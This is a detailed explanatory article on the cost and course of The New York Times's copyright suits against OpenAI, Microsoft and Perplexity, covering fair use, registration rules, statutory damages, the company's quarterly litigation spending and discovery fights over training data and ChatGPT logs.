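# The New York Times's disclosure that it has spent over $20 million suing OpenAI and Microsoft

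## What Sulzberger said, and the rules that make such lawsuits expensive

On 1 June 2026 A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, told news executives in Marseille that the paper's lawsuit over artificial intelligence had lasted two and a half years and cost more than $20 million. The New York Times Company sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's partner Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles without permission or payment to build AI products. The outcome will help decide whether AI companies in the United States must pay for the writing they train on.

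Sulzberger gave the figure in his opening remarks to the World News Media Congress, which the publishers' association WAN-IFRA runs. The Media Leader's *New York Times publisher warns journalism faces its 'Napster moment'* put the audience at more than 1,300 delegates from 60 countries. Sulzberger spent two sentences of a long speech on the cost. In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news...*, he called lawsuits "slow and expensive" and gave the two numbers. He then said that most news organisations "lack the resources to go to court to enforce their rights", and that AI companies doubtless know this.

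Sulzberger's remark about other publishers matters more than the $20 million legal bill, which is unremarkable for a large company in a large case. If he is right, the value of a publisher's copyright depends largely on how much the publisher can spend defending it. But he offered no evidence about what AI companies know, and he was speaking as a party to the case.

Three weeks later the Times's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, repeated the $20 million figure in an interview, as Axios reported in *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026). It is slightly unclear which suits the money covers. Sulzberger said "ours", in the singular, just after naming both the OpenAI case and a newer one against Perplexity, an AI search company. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times chief*, took him to mean both. The Times sued Perplexity only six months before the speech,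 so including that case probably changes the total little.

### The argument of the speech

Sulzberger began by listing what goes into an AI model: talent, computing power, energy and "data", the industry's word for books, music, journalism and much else. He said AI companies pay their engineers, chip suppliers and power companies, and no executive would consider doing otherwise, but they take writing without paying for it. He put private AI investment in the United States at nearly $350 billion in 2025 and estimated that less than half of 1% of it goes to the people and companies whose work goes into the models. The estimate is rough because licensing contracts are private, and he worked from the few whose size the press has reported.

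He also described a bargain that has broken down. Search engines took most of the advertising money but sent readers to news sites in return. A chatbot answers readers' questions itself, often using those sites' reporting, so the publisher loses the readers too. This part of the speech is closest to the Times's legal case, because harm to the market for the original work is one factor a judge must weigh.

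Sulzberger said in the speech that the Times spent over $2 billion in 2025 producing nearly half a million articles, photos, videos and podcasts. Its AI litigation has cost over $20 million in two and a half years, or about 1% of that one-year total. At the same rate, a local paper that spends $2 million a year on journalism would have $20,000 for lawyers.

Sulzberger had four pieces of advice for publishers facing AI companies:

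- Assert your rights, which he granted would take "courage – and sometimes resources".
- Deal carefully: ask whether a licence pays anything near fair value and leaves you a say in how the AI company uses your work. (The Times has itself licensed content to Amazon.)
- Lobby legislators for strong copyright, for bots that identify themselves, for disclosure of what AI companies use, and for liability when a chatbot defames someone.
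- Join with other publishers and other creative industries, through trade associations and amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders submit to a court.

He did not explain how a publisher that lacks the resources should get them. His call to join together was mainly about matching the AI industry's political spending, and he proposed no shared fund for lawsuits.

### Who is suing whom, and the fair use defence

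The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the federal court in Manhattan on 27 December 2023 and Perplexity in the same court on 5 December 2025, according to The New York Times Company's *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities*, a note in its annual report. In both suits it wants money and a court order to stop the copying. Its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft mainly concerns training, in which a company feeds text into a language model so that the model picks up its patterns, and the model's answers. The Times alleges that these answers can recite its articles word for word or summarise them so fully that nobody needs to visit its site. In its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), a draft it put to the court in June, the Times counts over 10 million registered works and claims "billions of dollars" in damages. OpenAI denies the claims and, in *Reporting the facts about the New York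 Times' lawsuit*, calls the suit a search for "an undeserved payday".

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original work; how much of it was copied; and the effect on the market for it. OpenAI argues that training is "transformative", meaning that it uses the articles for a new purpose. Two federal judges in California accepted that argument in June 2025, in suits by book authors against Anthropic and Meta. The Times replies that those authors failed to show that AI products compete with their books, whereas chatbots do compete with its journalism, according to Axios's *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled on fair use as of early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI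 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

Fair use makes a suit riskier and more expensive. It is a complete defence, so if OpenAI wins on it, OpenAI owes nothing for the use in question and the Times gets no return on the money it spent. Fair use also depends heavily on facts. A publisher has to show what went into the model, what comes out, and whether readers treat the answers as a replacement for the articles, and most of that evidence is on the defendant's computers.

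During discovery, each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence that the other requests, and in an AI case the volumes are enormous. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of its models' output and parts of its president's journal, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The newspapers and authors who had requested the logs then had to search them for useful evidence. A lawyer spending one minute on each log would need more than 700 years of full-time work, so in practice plaintiffs hire engineers and statisticians to sample and search the logs.

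Plaintiffs also have to produce records in discovery. OpenAI and Microsoft demanded records of how the Times uses AI tools. Wang refused because they had not shown that the records were relevant, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang*. The Times had also argued that the demand was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Judges do limit discovery on such grounds, but a party has to object first, and a newsroom of six people would face the same kind of demand without a legal department to answer it.

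### Registration and statutory damages

Whether the expense can pay off depends heavily on whether a publisher filed registration paperwork years earlier. An author in the United States owns the copyright in an article without registering it, but registration affects the right to sue. Section 411 of the copyright statute, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, bars anyone from suing over a US work until the Office has registered it or refused to.

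A copyright owner must wait for the Copyright Office to act on an application for registration before suing. Fourth Estate, a news organisation, sued a website that had kept its articles online after cancelling its licence, but it did so before the Office had acted on Fourth Estate's applications. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2019, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in the opinion that an owner who registers can recover for copying from before registration as well as after, in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019).

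Late registration destroys most of the suit's value. Under section 412, an owner cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees for copying that began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication.

Statutory damages are sums that a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. Under Section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), the owner can recover either proven losses plus any profits the infringer made from the copying, or statutory damages, which the court sets between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work. The ceiling rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, and the floor drops to $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to suspect it was infringing. Congress last raised these amounts in 1999. They apply per work, however many times the defendant copied it, and two defendants jointly liable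 for the same copying owe one award between them.

A publisher suing an AI company has a strong reason to choose statutory damages over actual damages and the infringer's profits. Each article is one of billions of texts that go into a model, so its owner would struggle to show that leaving it out would have changed anyone's revenue. To claim profits, the owner need only prove the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then show how much of it came from other sources, but OpenAI could easily point to other sources. Statutory damages don't require proof of lost revenue or profits. At the minimum of $750 per work, 10 million works would come to $7.5 billion, provided that the Times registered all of them in time and that a court found every one infringed and counted each as a separate work.

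The last condition is in dispute, and it matters most for publishers that exist mainly online. Until 2024 a news site registering its output had to submit complete copies of the site for each day, according to the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group that called this unfeasible. In July of that year the Copyright Office created a simpler route in *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024). A publisher can now cover a calendar month of updates with one application and one fee, as the office explains in *Help*. The law firm Steptoe gave the fee as $95 in its note on the draft rule, *US Copyright Office Proposes to Create New Copyright Group Registration Option*. In August 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) revised the definition of a news website to clarify who may use the route. These changes do not help with the years before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when AI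 companies were already gathering text and many news sites had registered nothing.

The new route may limit damages because the publisher registers each update as a collective work, a bundle of articles, and Section 504 treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when damages are calculated. Steptoe read the draft rule as allowing only one award per bundle. The Copyright Alliance (2024), which represents copyright owners, said a publisher can also claim for individual articles if it owns them and can show that each has independent economic value. *Copyright Office Announces Potential New Option for Registration of News Sites* (Sullivan, Bowman and Oberlander, 2024) adds that the registration covers any component the publisher fully owns. It would not cover wire-service copy or articles by freelancers who kept their rights.

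Suppose that a small-town paper published 500 articles online over five months, five a day on 100 days, and that an AI company copied them all for training. The table shows how much the paper could claim if it defeated the fair use defence.

| How the paper registered | Can it sue? | Statutory damages | Can it ask for legal fees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | None | No |
| After the copying began and more than three months after publication | Yes | None; it must prove its losses or the infringer's profits | No |
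| In time, with each day's update counting as one work | Yes | $75,000 to $3 million; up to $15 million if wilful | Yes |
| In time, with each article counting as one work | Yes | $375,000 to $15 million; up to $75 million if wilful | Yes |

At $95 a month, registering those five months would have cost the paper $475. Without registration, the paper has to prove its loss. If a licence typically cost $20 an article (also an invented figure), that loss might be $10,000.

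Even in the bottom row, only $375,000 is guaranteed, under 2% of what the Times has spent. The court decides whether to award more, and the congressional report on the 1976 Copyright Act says a court may consider evidence of actual harm when it picks a figure within the range. To get the $75 million, the Times would have to prove wilful infringement on every article, against a company that will say it sincerely believed in fair use and can cite two federal judges who agreed.

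### Who pays the lawyers

In US courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. In copyright cases, section 505 lets the court order the loser to pay the winner's reasonable legal fees but doesn't require it, so a publisher can't count on getting its money back. A publisher that loses may also have to pay some of OpenAI's fees. If the publisher registered its work late, section 412, as worded, bars it from recovering fees for infringement but still lets a winning defendant ask for fees.

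A plaintiff without money can look for lawyers who will work on a contingency fee, taking a share of the winnings, often around a third, and getting nothing if the client loses. At a one-third share, a firm that expected to spend $20 million of its own time and money would need a recovery of $60 million to break even if it were certain to win, and $120 million if its odds were even. The award shrinks with the number of registered works, and a third of the small-town paper's guaranteed $375,000 is only $125,000. Its suit might well cost less than the Times's, but perhaps not much less, since the fair use question and the discovery needed to answer it are largely the same for 500 articles as for 10 million.

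A class action addresses that mismatch by letting one or a few plaintiffs sue for everyone with the same claim. The fixed costs fall on one case, and the lawyers take their fee from the common recovery. A judge must first agree that the claims are alike enough to try together, and must later approve any settlement. Book authors had filed class actions against OpenAI before the Times sued. The Authors Guild noted in *New York Times Sues OpenAI and Microsoft for Copyright Infringement* that it filed its own in September 2023, and that a group of nonfiction authors filed another that December with the same law firm that represents the Times. Late registration remains a problem in a class action, because works that can't earn statutory damages add little to the common recovery, so lawyers have a reason to leave them out of the class.

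In litigation funding, an outside investor pays for the suit in return for part of the proceeds, and usually loses that money if the case fails. This can let a plaintiff with a strong claim keep going against a defendant that hopes to outspend it. But a funder makes the same calculation as a contingency lawyer and wants a return on top, so the claim has to be larger still. A funder considering the small-town paper's case would probably check first when the paper registered its copyrights.

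## What the Times's accounts show it has spent

Sulzberger's figure of over $20 million was true but low. The Times had recorded $28.3 million in AI litigation costs by the end of March 2026, two months before he spoke, and had passed $20 million by September 2025. Investors could have worked out the total themselves, because the company has reported the cost every quarter since the start of 2024, on a separate line of its accounts headed Generative AI Litigation Costs.

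### The quarterly figures

The Times spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024 and $13.3 million in 2025, according to the annual results in The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2026). The company later reported another $4.2 million for the first three months of 2026 (The New York Times Company, 2026).

The table splits these sums by quarter. Each results release gives the cost for the latest quarter and for the same quarter a year earlier, so The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the second quarter and its *Form 8-K* (2025) for the third cover those quarters in both 2024 and 2025. The figures for the first quarter of 2024 are the annual totals minus the other three quarters. Operating profit is what the company has left after its running costs, including the litigation, but before interest and tax.

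| Quarter | AI litigation cost ($m) | Running total ($m) | Cost after tax ($m) | Operating profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 48.4 |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 79.4 |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 76.7 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 146.6 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 4.4 | 15.2 | 3.2 | 58.6 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 3.5 | 18.7 | 2.6 | 106.6 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 2.4 | 21.1 | 1.8 | 104.8 |
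| Oct–Dec 2025 | 3.0 | 24.1 | 2.2 | 161.6 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 4.2 | 28.3 | 3.1 | 90.6 |

The total passed $20 million in the third quarter of 2025. The Times published that quarter's results on 5 November 2025, almost seven months before the speech in Marseille.

The suit cost the Times an average of $1.5 million a quarter in the first six months, but over the next seven quarters the average was $3.6 million, so a publisher that budgeted from the early figures would have set aside too little. The cost also more than doubled from one quarter to the next in 2024 and nearly halved between the first and third quarters of 2025. The Times can easily absorb these swings, but a small publisher might find them almost as hard to manage as the total.

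The Times spent much of the money before it knew how much of its case the court would allow to proceed. OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court in early 2024 to dismiss several of the claims, and the judge ruled on 26 March 2025, according to The New York Times Company's annual report (*Form 10-K*). By the end of that month the Times had spent $15.2 million.

### Why Sulzberger's number was so low

He spoke two months into a new quarter. If spending had continued at the previous quarter's rate, the total by 1 June would have been about $31 million, about 50% more than the figure he gave.

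He had no obvious reason to understate the figure, since a larger one would have supported his argument that lawsuits cost more than most publishers can pay. He may have used an old figure, or rounded down a long way to be safe.

He may instead have meant the cost after tax. Legal bills reduce a company's taxable profit, which by the Times's figures saves it about 26 cents per dollar spent on these suits. Its after-tax total at the end of March 2026 was $20.9 million, which closely fits "over $20 million". I would not put much weight on the match, though, because it is odd to quote a legal bill after tax.

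The tax saving matters when comparing the Times with poorer publishers, because only a company with taxable profits gets it. A newspaper that loses money bears the full legal cost, at least until it has profits that the loss can offset. A nonprofit newsroom normally pays no income tax for a legal bill to reduce.

The Times has kept spending since the speech, recording $3.8 million for July to September 2026, according to *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026), a report for the Japanese trade site Media Innovation. If April to June cost about as much as the quarters on either side, the total was roughly $36 million by the end of September and will be around $40 million by the end of the year.

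### Which suits and which costs the figure covers

Tobitt took Sulzberger's figure to include the newer suit against Perplexity. Whether or not Sulzberger meant to include it, the Times had spent more than $20 million on the case against OpenAI and Microsoft alone.

In its releases for the second and third quarters of 2025, the Times attributed the cost to "a lawsuit against Microsoft Corporation and Open AI Inc." and OpenAI's affiliates, so all $21.1 million spent up to that September was for a single case. The Times sued Perplexity that December, and in its next release, in February 2026, it began referring to "certain lawsuits" instead.

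The company has not said how the $7.2 million it recorded over the following two quarters divides between the suits. So by March 2026 the case against OpenAI and Microsoft had cost between $21.1 million and $28.3 million. The figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because the Perplexity suit was less than four months old and quarterly spending did not jump when it began. The Times spent $3.0 million in the quarter when it sued Perplexity, down from $3.2 million a year earlier, and $4.2 million in the next quarter, down from $4.4 million a year earlier. A lull in the older case could have hidden some of the new spending, but not much.

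The total probably leaves out some costs. The Times began reporting the cost separately only in the quarter after it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, so its ordinary expenses for 2023 include whatever it paid lawyers to investigate the copying and draft the complaint. The first full quarter of the suit cost only $1.0 million, which suggests that the preparation did not cost much more than that, though this is a guess.

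It is unclear whether the reported costs include staff time, because the Times doesn't define "litigation-related costs" in its releases. The Times has its own legal department, and its engineers and editors presumably have to find records when the defendants demand them. Their salaries may well be recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

The terms on which the Times pays its outside lawyers are also private. The regular quarterly costs suggest that it isn't relying on a pure contingency fee. But some firms accept lower hourly rates in return for a bonus if the client wins, and an arrangement like that could look much the same in the accounts until the case ended. If the Times has one, winning would push the final cost well above the running total. (It would presumably not mind.)

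### Why adjusted profit leaves the cost out

Companies usually include their legal bills in general administrative costs, where outsiders can't see them. The New York Times Company reports the cost of suing OpenAI and Microsoft separately, as a "special item". Its managers think investors should set this cost aside when they judge the business, because it arises from "discrete, complex and unusual proceedings" and does not reflect how the business is performing. The company does not report its other litigation expenses this way.

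The cost still counts in full against operating profit and net income. It drops out of adjusted operating profit, a measure that the company defines for itself. For 2025 the calculation starts with operating profit of $431.6 million and adds back:

- $85.0 million of depreciation and amortisation, the yearly charge for assets bought earlier
- $13.3 million of AI litigation costs
- $20.3 million of severance, pension and property charges

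The Times's adjusted profit for 2025 was $550.1 million, or 19.5% of revenue. It would have been $536.8 million, or 19.0%, if the Times had included the litigation costs. Growth from 2024 would have been about 21% either way, because the Times also left out $10.8 million in litigation costs that year. The after-tax cost in 2025 was 6 cents a share, compared with earnings of $2.09 a share.

Leaving the cost out is defensible because lawsuits end and the size of this legal bill doesn't measure demand for subscriptions. But the argument gets weaker the longer the spending goes on. By March 2026 the Times had recorded the cost for nine quarters in a row and had started a second suit, and at some point enforcing copyright against AI companies becomes a normal publishing expense.

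The treatment is also a little lopsided, because adjusted profit includes the Times's licensing revenue, presumably with Amazon's payments in it, but excludes what the Times spends on suing AI companies that have not paid. The company lists the litigation cost on its own line, so readers can subtract it themselves.

### What the Times can afford

These suits are cheap for the Times. In 2025 it had $2.82 billion of revenue and $550.5 million of free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations minus spending on things like buildings and equipment. Its AI litigation that year cost about 0.5% of revenue, or nine days of free cash flow. The largest effect on operating profit so far was a reduction of about 7% in the first quarter of 2025, when profits were seasonally low.

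Sulzberger said the Times spent over $2 billion on its journalism in 2025, but that figure is hard to find in the accounts. They include journalism in "cost of revenue", which also covers expenses such as serving subscribers and advertisers and totaled $1.39 billion. The company's operating costs excluding sales and marketing were $2.09 billion, so he was probably counting nearly everything that supports the newsroom, including product development and administration. The 2025 litigation cost was about 1% of the $1.39 billion.

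The Times also has a lot of spare money. It ended 2025 with $1.2 billion in cash and marketable securities and no debt. It earned $38.3 million in interest and similar income that year, nearly three times what it spent on the AI suits. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $56.3 million buying back its own shares, about twice its AI litigation bill since the start of 2024. It had also just raised its quarterly dividend by 5 cents a share. With about 161 million shares outstanding, the increase costs about $8 million a quarter, roughly twice what the lawsuits cost.

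The Times's income is also growing. Digital advertising brought in $114.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 20.7% from a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains 20.7% to $114 million* (2026). That increase of nearly $20 million is more than the Times spent on AI litigation in all of 2025. In the third quarter, revenue reached $768.5 million and net income rose 19.2% to $97.4 million, according to Katz's *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (2026). Litigation cost $3.8 million that quarter, again about 0.5% of revenue.

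These results could weaken the Times's claim of market harm in court, since OpenAI can point to the publisher's 13.8 million subscribers and rising profits. The Times can reply that it might have grown faster without the copying, and that the fair use test also covers harm to a potential market, such as the market for AI licences. Investors also seem to take the danger seriously. Katz noted that Kopit Levien faced several questions about AI's effect on the business even after a strong quarter.

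Shareholders would struggle to stop the suits, even if they lost patience with years of legal bills and no certain return. A trust for the descendants of Adolph Ochs, who bought the newspaper in 1896, can elect 70% of the board, according to The New York Times Company. Sulzberger, who chairs the company, is one of those descendants.

OpenAI and Microsoft are therefore very unlikely to win by making the case too long and expensive for the Times to continue. At the 2025 rate of spending, the $1.1 billion in cash and securities the company held at the end of March 2026 would pay for about 80 more years of litigation.

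## What the money paid for in the case against OpenAI and Microsoft

Almost three years after suing, the Times has received no payment from OpenAI or Microsoft, and no judge has decided whether they infringed its copyright. The Times does not break down the legal bill between lawyers, experts and computing in its accounts. But the court record shows what work the case required. Much of it was discovery, in which the Times obtained evidence from OpenAI and then paid experts to determine what it proved.

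### From the complaint to the consolidated case

The Times sued in December 2023 after talks with OpenAI produced no deal. OpenAI says it had talked in good faith and learned of the suit by reading about it in the Times. Other publishers were signing contracts at the time. Fortune (2023) noted that the Associated Press had opened part of its archive to OpenAI that July, and that the German publisher Axel Springer had just agreed to a three-year deal.

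Besides copyright infringement, the Times accused the two companies of unfair competition, trademark dilution and violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). That law forbids removing details such as an author's name or a copyright notice from a work if doing so would help someone infringe its copyright. In their motions to dismiss before Judge Stein, OpenAI and Microsoft barely challenged the central claim, about copying articles for training. OpenAI argued only that the Times had sued too late over some of the older copying, according to The New York Times Company.

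Stein heard the arguments in January 2025, together with those in suits by the New York Daily News and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, according to OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025). On 26 March he dismissed the unfair competition and DMCA claims but allowed the Times to replead the DMCA claims, and it repleaded some of them in May. The other disputed claims survived. The ruling was a victory for the newspaper, as Michigan Public's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025) reported, but the Times had waited 15 months for permission to pursue a case whose core the defendants had barely challenged.

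Stein's written opinion, issued that April, also hurt the plaintiffs. He held that two works are not "substantially similar" in law if they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes that passage from the opinion. On his view, a ChatGPT answer can repeat the news in a Times article without infringing, as long as the wording is different.

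Also in April, a panel of federal judges consolidated the Times's suit and others against OpenAI before Stein. This should save money, because the plaintiffs can question witnesses and search evidence together. The Times and the Daily News papers, for instance, ran a joint search of ChatGPT logs. But consolidation ties the Times to everyone else's disputes and timetable. Law360's *In Re*, a running list of rulings in the case, names 32 law firms.

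### Searching the training data

Only OpenAI had the datasets that show which Times articles went into its models. It set up machines where the plaintiffs could inspect the text, so they had to do the searching and pay for it.

In November 2024 some of that work disappeared, and the Times accused OpenAI of destroying data. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to one machine, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was wrongly storing its searches. It says no actual data disappeared and the Times only had to run the searches again. OpenAI has a stake in this account, and its timeline of the case lists no ruling on who was to blame. But even rerunning the searches probably added to the Times's costs, because experts usually charge by the hour.

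The plaintiffs then had to decide what counts as a match, since the text in a dataset can differ slightly from the published article. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes the two-part test that the Times and the Daily News papers chose. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words, after the experts strip out quotations. A 600-word article has 598 overlapping three-word sequences, so at least 479 must appear. The plaintiffs want Stein to rule now only on articles that pass, and would leave the rest to a jury.

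The Times is pressing claims over 6,030,928 articles from 1928 to 2024, well below the 10 million registered works it counted in its complaint. The news plaintiffs' claims together cover 10.8 million works. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says there is no evidence of copying for about 4.5 million of those, because the plaintiffs' own experts found only 6.3 million in the training data. Even if OpenAI is right, the remaining 6.3 million works would make a very large claim.

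One batch of articles took much less searching. OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text to language researchers. The licence allowed only non-commercial use. For these articles the plaintiffs can cite a named dataset and a contract instead of a statistical match, so this evidence is probably some of the cheapest in the case.

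### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The Times also needed records of ChatGPT's answers to show that the answers copy its articles or replace them. It first asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting conversations, including those that users had chosen to delete. Magistrate Judge Wang, who handles discovery, ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to do the work of storing the logs separately and explaining to users why their deleted chats still existed. In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to keep the logs, with exceptions, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

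The two sides fought harder over how many logs OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The plaintiffs later asked for a sample of 20 million, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it with users' identities removed.

In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the logs itself for runs of words that matched the articles, and to hand over only the conversations that looked relevant. This would have saved the plaintiffs money by leaving them far fewer conversations to read. But it would also have let OpenAI choose the evidence, and the search could have missed chats in which ChatGPT paraphrased a whole article.

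The News Plaintiffs (2025) told Wang that OpenAI's concern for privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the order to letting people who sue Google read millions of Gmail users' private emails. When Wang would not change her mind, OpenAI appealed to Stein. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court, and out of proportion to the needs of the case.

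Stein rejected the appeal on 5 January 2026 (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). OpenAI removed personal details and gave the plaintiffs access under tight controls. According to Bloomberg Law, Wang added the further 88 million logs in March, which dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied text. This brought the total to 108 million.

The legal argument over the order may not have cost the Times much. OpenAI made four filings against it in four weeks, and the plaintiffs had to answer them, but the Times's total litigation bill for that quarter was $3.0 million. The bill rose to $4.2 million in the next quarter, when the experts could start working on the logs.

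The experts found few copies, which was awkward for the Times. OpenAI's expert searched the first 20 million conversations and counted 24 cases in which ChatGPT had reproduced one of the articles word for word. The plaintiffs' experts found similarly low rates. The opening expert reports from all sides identified 68 alleged cases across the 108 million conversations, and the longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words long. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, the 1.4 billion conversations the Times first wanted would contain only about 1,700 copies.

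OpenAI got one of its best statistics from logs that the Times fought for months to obtain. The logs may still help the plaintiffs, because word-for-word copying is the narrowest thing to look for, and the Times also objects to summaries. One of the main questions before Stein is whether those summaries matter legally.

### What the defendants wanted from the Times

Wang refused the demand for records of the Times's own use of AI because fair use depends on what the defendant did with the work, according to SDNY Blog. OpenAI still raised the subject in its summary judgment papers. It describes an internal Times tool called ChatExplorer, which runs on OpenAI's models, and cites testimony from the Times's witnesses about using AI for advertising. OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of how much it used the models.

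Other evidence came from internal messages. OpenAI announced its web-browsing bot in March 2023 and explained how sites could block it. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, on 1 April, but the paper waited nearly a year before blocking the bot. OpenAI now argues that this delay amounted to permission.

The Times's business records are also part of the case, and OpenAI uses the newspaper's growth to argue that ChatGPT has not harmed it. Any publisher that sues over lost readers will pay lawyers and staff to collect figures that the defendant then uses against it.

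### The sanctions request

On 9 July 2026 the news plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. They allege that it deleted ChatGPT logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search for their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They say an OpenAI employee's recent testimony contradicts what the company had told them (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice in a heavily fought case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

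If the plaintiffs are right about the tools, they paid experts for searches that OpenAI could have run itself. The court could make OpenAI cover some of that cost. If it finds that OpenAI destroyed the missing logs on purpose, it could also let a jury assume that the logs would have hurt OpenAI's case.

OpenAI has already lost one dispute of this sort. A later entry in Law360's *In Re* records that in April 2026 a judge gave the plaintiffs more time to question an OpenAI employee who had come unprepared. The judge also blamed the "pattern of repeated objections" from OpenAI's lawyer. Extra questioning fills gaps in the evidence, but the plaintiffs' lawyers have to prepare and attend again.

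The plaintiffs also lose some of these disputes. In January 2026, Wang rejected most of a batch of their requests for further evidence, according to Law360. In November 2025, the book authors had won an order for messages between OpenAI's in-house lawyers about deleted datasets. Stein overturned it ten weeks later, so the authors got nothing for the money they had spent winning and defending it.

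The sanctions request was still undecided in September, and it has held up part of the main case. The plaintiffs have not yet asked for a ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers, because they say the court must first deal with the missing evidence.

### The change of plan on Microsoft

The Times also paid to argue contributory infringement, a legal theory that a ruling in another case later undermined. The theory makes a company liable for helping others infringe, and Stein let the claim go forward in 2025. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that internet providers are not liable for their customers' infringement just because they fail to cut those customers off. OpenAI told Stein in June that the ruling also barred the news companies' claim, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

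The Times had to redraft its complaint. The new version it proposed that month centred on direct infringement and included more about Microsoft's own role, according to World IP Review's *New York Times reframes OpenAI suit, sharpens focus on Microsoft*.

Stein blocked part of the plan on 6 August, ruling that the Times and the regional papers could not allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models because they had not justified changing their theory so late (Whitford, 2026, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*). OpenAI says that on the same day he also dismissed claims in the suits brought by the Times and by Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag. The Times filed its revised complaint on 21 August, two weeks before the main fair use briefs.

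### The arguments on fair use

On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. In a 92-page joint brief, the plaintiffs asked him to find the defendants liable for copying the articles at several stages, from collecting them to answering users' questions, and to reject the fair use defence.

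They also want him to count each article, rather than each issue of the paper, as a separate work for damages. A daily newspaper published from 1928 to 2024 would have only about 35,000 issues, compared with the Times's 6 million articles, so a great deal of money depends on this point.

OpenAI says its purpose was new because journalists wrote the articles for people to read, whereas it used them to teach a model to write new text. It says the articles have weaker copyright protection because they are mostly factual, and cites sports results from 1941 and a TV schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics among the works in the suit. It admits that training may have involved copying whole articles, but says what matters is how much of them the public gets to see.

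OpenAI relies on tests by both sides' experts to show that the public sees very little. The results below all come from OpenAI's brief.

| Test | Who ran it | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 word-for-word copies |
| Prompts about 710 random articles | OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 answers | No copies |
| Prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of each article |
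| Attempts to force copying | Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of their works; on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The plaintiffs' test gives some idea of the resources a large AI case requires. Their brief calculates that OpenAI would charge about $6,800 to generate a million 500-word articles. At that length and price, the test's 250 million answers would have cost about $1.7 million before any analysis. The actual cost could be far lower, because the answers may have been shorter and the experts used some models that OpenAI does not sell. Even so, few newsrooms could consider running such a test.

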